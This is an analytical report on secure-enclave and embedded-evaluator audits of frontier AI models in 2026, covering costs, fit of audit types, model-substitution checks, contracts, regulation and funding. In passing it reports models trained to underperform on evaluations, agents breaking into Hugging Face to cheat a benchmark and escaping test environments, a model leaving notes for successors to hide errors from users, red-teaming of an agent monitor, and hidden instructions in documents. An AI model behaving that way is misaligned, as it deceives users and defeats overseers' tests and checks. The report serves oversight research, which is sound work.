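Trask and colleagues are almost certainly right about computing overhead, though their pilots didn't establish it. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured for their 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, an evaluator could get thousand-token replies to 10,000 prompts in about 66 minutes normally and 70 minutes in confidential mode. Even with a 40 per cent loss of speed, the run would take under two hours, far less time than two organisations need to negotiate a contract.

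Their account leaves out a third cost, engineering, which is why some of Google's code could not be inspected in the 2026 pilot. With a larger model, the developer would also have to adapt its software to confidential mode and perhaps split the model across several servers, each with its own attestation. This work could easily cost more than the legal fees, and the developer would do most of it.

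Many of these steps should take less work with repetition. The first contract has to settle who is responsible for a leak, who may publish the results and what happens if the test finds something dangerous, but later contracts can reuse those terms. If both sides approve a fixed program that reads prompts and returns replies, the evaluator can change the prompts without a new code review. A new model may need new inference code, but an automatic check that hidden code calls only approved functions would replace some of the manual review.

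Trask and colleagues hope that standard attestation software will eventually need almost no human effort. Two evaluators tested the same Gemini model, so Google could have recorded how much of the work done for one carried over to the other. That record would be better evidence of the effort future audits will need than the length of one call.

### Which audits suit a sealed machine

A fixed list of prompts suits an enclave well because both sides can check the program beforehand, it runs without intervention, and it releases only replies or a score.

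In open-ended red teaming, a tester tries to make the model misbehave and chooses each prompt after reading the last reply. So the parties can't approve every prompt in advance, but they could approve a chat program for the tester to use. The developer couldn't see what the tester was doing, though. This would matter little with a public model, but a tester using a version without safety training could collect dangerous answers, so the developer would probably want to vet the tester and limit the number of prompts.

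Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to audit in an enclave. The enclave protects both sides by running only code they have approved, but an agent trying to break into a practice network writes and runs new code as it goes. The parties could instead approve a closed environment and let the agent run any code inside it. The enclave would then have to contain the whole practice network, which is feasible for simulated systems. Tasks on the live internet are harder to keep private, because every search or download reveals something about the test to an outside server and opens a route for secrets to leak.

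Research on a model's internals produces too much revealing data to take out of an enclave. Suppose each of 80 layers produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. The full record of a 1,000-token reply is then about 1.3 gigabytes, and its dimensions alone reveal the number and width of the layers. An evaluator who knows what to look for could run a probe, a small program that detects one feature in this record, inside the enclave and take out a single number per reply. But much interpretability research is exploratory, and the researcher doesn't know beforehand what to look for. Trask and colleagues mention probing among the tests for which some evaluators receive the model's weights.

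Fine-tuning could happen entirely inside the enclave, since the evaluator needs only the altered model's answers. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower in confidential mode with the settings they recommend. Memory is the larger obstacle. Full fine-tuning typically needs at least 12 bytes per parameter, because the GPUs store corrections to the weights and running averages of those corrections. The trillion-parameter model would therefore need about 12 terabytes, the capacity of 66 B200s. Lighter methods, which train only a small add-on, need much less memory and may be enough to test whether an attacker could remove the model's safeguards.

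Reviews of documents and staff practice are the worst fit. An enclave could help with part of the work, as in Bicakci's design for grant applications. A language model in the enclave scores each application against a secret rubric, and the enclave signs a record of the model, rubric and document used. An auditor could examine a developer's incident reports in the same way. However, the signed record wouldn't show that the model's judgement was right, and Bicakci warns that a document may contain hidden instructions to the model. The developer would also choose which reports to submit. The auditor would still have to talk to staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures.

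### Checking that customers get the audited model

An audit is of little use to customers if the company gives them a different model from the one audited. In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes in advance a signed list of hashes of the approved model, rubric, instructions and software, and an outside verifier checks the attestation report against it. For an AI audit, the list would have to cover the weights, the inference code, any standing instructions to the model and the safety filters. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list, because an organisation that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

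This would identify the model in the test. To show which model customers use, the company would have to serve them from attested machines too, as in the Cambridge design. That is more realistic than it once seemed if the loss of speed is only 1 to 3 per cent. But a company may run several versions of the same model, compressed to different degrees or converted for different chips, each with its own hash. The list would have to include all of them, and the evaluator might have time to test only one.

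A less demanding check is to send harmless prompts to the model in the enclave, later send the same prompts to the public service, where they would look like ordinary traffic, and compare the answers. Suppose the company sends 5 per cent of requests to a different model, and every check that reaches that model reveals the substitution. The chance that 100 checks all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Real checks would be less reliable, because the same model can word an answer differently on different hardware, and two versions of a model may answer most prompts alike. The method would therefore detect a switch to a very different model more easily than a small change.

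Neither method helps if the model behaves differently during tests. Petrie and colleagues call it a "very difficult open problem" to design evaluations that hold up when a developer has trained a model to underperform on them. Proving that no such training took place would require examining the training process, which is also hard without exposing the developer's secrets. Secret prompts offer some protection, since the developer can't train the model to recognise those exact questions, but the model could still learn what safety tests usually look like.

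## How frontier models were audited in 2026, and the demand for technical secrecy

While Google and OpenMined were preparing a blind test of a small Gemini model, outside evaluators were examining much larger models using more ordinary methods. They sent questions to the developers' servers under contract and read internal documents, and by the autumn of 2026 some were working in a developer's office. The published terms for this work include fairly detailed protections for the developers' secrets, but mostly rely on trust to keep the evaluators' tests secret.

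### Testing before release

Government institutes test new models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions a similar voluntary agreement with the British institute. The NIST announcement does not cover who at a company may see the institute's questions.

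OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how private evaluators tested GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also offered "zero-data retention where needed". Evaluators therefore apparently sent their questions to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI promised only in some cases not to keep them.

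The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. Testers must keep secret the contract's terms, the "work product" of the engagement and any non-public information about the company, and they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. The excerpts don't specifically promise to keep testers' questions away from the staff who train the models, though the full contracts may. Testers can keep using material they already had, such as a private test, but a test written during the engagement might count as work product, which OpenAI treats as its own confidential information.

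One excerpt refers neutrally to a "disclosing party" and a "receiving party", so it may protect the tester's secrets too. Its duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, so an evaluator that wanted to reuse a test for longer would need to be sure its questions qualified as trade secrets.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, guards developers' secrets more closely than its own tests. Under the rules it described in February (METR, 2026), it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's replies, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. More of METR's staff can see its own tasks and methods, and it eventually publishes much of that work. METR can probably do this because tasks that measure how long a model can work alone are rarely dangerous to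 publish, whereas an institute that tests models with questions about pathogens can't publish them.

### Audits with no test to hide

Some of the most important audits of 2026 didn't depend on secret questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also let METR review private evidence about how well they controlled the AI agents working inside their companies. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then decided which private evidence could appear in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself.

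In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR found this by reading Anthropic's argument. A secure enclave would have made no difference, since Anthropic had written the evidence and METR had no test to protect.

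In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In this kind of work, the developer has to learn about the attacks so that it can fix the weaknesses they reveal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and were under pressure to let outsiders look more closely.

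Anthropic first named Accenture, the consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

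Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data or communications with lawyers, and they usually can't see the models' architecture. Anthropic was worried that architectural details might leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details, after an internal review, when an important question depends on them.

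Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a cut was excessive. Other evaluators get less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of evaluator. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator at the top level.

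OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months and two public reports. OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
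| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first. No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In thezvi's view, this falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, can speak only to certain staff, and aren't responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, from a Russian technology site, adds that OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual property reasons.

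Neither arrangement, as these accounts describe it, hides an evaluator's test from the developer. A METR employee who writes new questions on an Anthropic laptop stores them on equipment that Anthropic administers. The evaluators' independence depends on their right to publish and on the public's ability to see when a company has removed something. In Transluce's work for OpenAI, the tests belong to the developer and the outsider wants to read them, which reverses the usual problem.

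### Whether contracts and promises are enough

Developers and evaluators may be content with contracts. Google says contracts and no-logging rules have kept outside prompts confidential so far, and no public case seems to contradict this. Evaluators can also rotate their questions, as MLCommons does with the reserve prompts for AILuminate.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from people who have no reason to defend the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework on which Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, bases its work. It proposes that companies commit not to view, retain or train on an auditor's test material without the auditor's consent. It suggests backing this promise with canary data, distinctive strings that an evaluator plants in a test to check later whether a model has learned them.

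A random canary string of 16 hexadecimal characters has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a model that can complete one has almost certainly trained on it. But a model's failure to reproduce a canary is poor evidence that the developer kept its promise, because a model may train on a string once without memorising it. Small models likewise gained almost nothing from a single copy of a mathematics test.

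Trask and colleagues point out that a contract can't rule out an accident, and METR's log of near-misses shows that careful organisations make mistakes. A newer worry comes from the summer's incidents. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A no-logging promise covers what a developer's staff and systems do with test questions, but it doesn't stop an agent from going looking for the answers. Nobody has reported an agent stealing an outside evaluator's questions in this way.

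Contracts are probably enough to protect harmless tests that an evaluator can replace, but they are less adequate for hazardous ones. The institutes that own hazardous tests publish very little about how they protect them, so it is hard to tell whether they are satisfied with contracts or use them only because they have had no alternative.

### Whether evaluators want access more than secrecy

The choices evaluators made in 2026 support this explanation fairly well. METR and Apollo negotiated for training records, monitoring data and conversations with staff. A secret set of questions, however well protected, would have revealed less about the problems that had just embarrassed the companies. According to The Geek, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training for its successors to hide errors and unwanted behavior from users. An evaluator can find such notes by reading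 the training records, but would probably miss them if limited to sending the model five hundred questions.

Many evaluators also doubt how much test scores mean. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results tell us much beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says evaluations become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents. Keeping the questions secret does not fix a test that predicts real behavior poorly.

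Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word, and their scale shows where a blind test would fit:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's statements, plus tests over a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Mostly direct evidence gathered over months, including a check that the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more |
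| AAL-3 | Full access to company information and continuous monitoring over years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect deliberate deception, including signed reports from hardware | Several million dollars a year |

They give these costs "with very high uncertainty". The Gemini pilot examined one model through its replies, which is roughly what an auditor does at the lowest level. Better secrecy would make the pilot's score more trustworthy, but it wouldn't raise the audit's level, because the auditor would learn nothing more about the company. Spending another $200,000 on examining how the company decides to release a model could do more to raise it. In this framework, enclaves, or at least the attestation they provide, become important only at levels near the top, which it describes as infeasible today.

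Some evidence suggests there is demand for technical secrecy. Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments that stop the company from observing or influencing a test. They cite OpenMined's work with Anthropic and the British institute, but noted in January 2026 that this work had covered only "small, non-production systems". AVERI then took part in the Gemini pilot. Evaluators who own reusable tests, such as AVERI's partner MLCommons or the Singapore institute, clearly value secrecy.

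Deeper access could also create demand for privacy technology. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because it fears a leak. A method that let METR analyze a model and receive only an agreed result could ease some of that concern. The embedded evaluators have so far accepted not knowing the architecture, perhaps because their questions seldom depended on it.

### What a developer gains from a test it can't see

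OpenAI's post illustrates why a developer might prefer an open exchange. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve with its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible before it published the weights. It shared the method and results with outside reviewers for several weeks, and their recommendations changed the final procedure. OpenAI's engineers could use these comments because both sides saw the same material. From a single score on a hidden test, the engineers would have learned that something was wrong but not what to fix.

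This objection is weaker than it first appears because the evaluator can choose how much to report. Suppose a blind test finds that a model gives unsafe replies to 2 per cent of prompts about hate speech and 9 per cent of prompts about cyberattacks. Engineers would know to focus on cyberattacks without seeing any of the prompts. Google received a similar breakdown in AVERI's confidential report.

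Developers also have reasons to want scores that others believe. Trask and colleagues say that without a blind test, a developer can't get a fully robust endorsement, because someone can always suspect a leak. Isaac and colleagues say that policymakers, researchers and business customers need to trust benchmark results. A company that has done honest work on safety benefits less from it if buyers can't tell its score from a contaminated one.

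The value of that reassurance depends on what rivals do. If every major developer submitted to blind tests, a company that refused would seem to be hiding something. While hardly any do, refusing carries no penalty, and the first company to volunteer pays for the engineering and risks a bad result. A developer that suspects contamination raised its scores has even less reason to go first.

Google's reasons were somewhat unusual. It sells the enclave service that the pilot used, so a successful test also advertised its product, and the weights never left its own infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI don't run a comparable public cloud. Demand would be more convincing if a developer published a blind score, good or bad, to persuade its customers.

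### What the rules ask for

The US federal government has relied on pledges. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR describes the steps as voluntary, and the pledges it reports don't include keeping test questions secret or using any particular technology.

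The accord also did not settle how evaluators would be funded or what access they would have. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay the evaluators and how they will support themselves. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed. Evaluators facing such a dispute are likely to negotiate first for the right to talk to staff.

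The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. It also lets the European Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

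Developers who sign the Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test without permission. They don't have to prove that they have kept the promise, so an evaluator in Europe still relies on trust and a regulator's oversight. The Code mentions attested enclaves only as a measure for protecting a developer's own weights from theft, so a developer could follow it closely and never put an evaluator's questions into one.

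The lack of a requirement only partly explains why developers haven't bought enclaves for audits, since no federal law made Anthropic give METR six desks either. The companies accepted that burden when their agents' behavior became a political problem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its November agreements to the commitments it had made in the White House accord. The public pressure was about agents that had escaped their test environments, and hardly anyone was complaining that safety scores were contaminated. If the summer's scandal had been a leaked biology test, the companies might have offered enclaves.

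A legal duty to admit auditors wouldn't necessarily change this, because a company could meet it with an API, a no-logging promise and a confidentiality agreement. Privacy technology would benefit more from a rule that developers must be unable to read certain tests, such as those on biological weapons, or must prove which model an auditor tested. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, said that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure third-party assessments. A strict rule might therefore leave some developers without a qualified auditor, at least for a while.

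### Who has paid for it

Most of the money has come from philanthropy. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended for OpenMined's work on PySyft and secure enclaves in frontier model evaluations. The grant followed earlier support in September 2023. OpenMined thanks Coefficient Giving for supporting the work from early prototypes to the Gemini pilot.

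At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, the same sum would pay for 18 to 36 basic audits. The comparison would be poor if the software ends up serving hundreds of evaluations, since each later one would cost less. Still, a funder has had to spend this much before any developer or evaluator was ready to pay for the method out of an ordinary audit budget.

On 27 March 2026 the US government's CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined. Such agreements let a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and know-how with an outside partner, but not give it money. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and advice. The examples in the announcement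 are effects on the workforce and productivity, for which the sensitive material would often be an employer's data.

The agreement is a sign of official interest, but it doesn't oblige any developer to put a model into an enclave. CAISI is in a good position to ask for that, since it already tests unreleased models and some of its work concerns national security. A CAISI test of a frontier model, using questions the developer couldn't read, would be better evidence of government demand than a research agreement is.

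The evaluators contribute mostly time. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though it says companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and credits to run them. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, and some decline. A nonprofit that doesn't charge for its work has little to spend on confidential hardware and the engineers to run it. The developer would normally have to pay for both, but it already has an arrangement it finds convenient.

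By December 2026 only one developer seems to have announced a double-blind test of a confidential model. The Singapore institute appears to be the only government body to have run one with real secrets on both sides, since the British institute's 2024 trial used public stand-ins for them. Anthropic, the developer in that trial, had rehearsed a way to let outsiders test a model they couldn't see, but when it gave METR access two years later, it protected its architecture by leaving it out of the material the evaluators could read.
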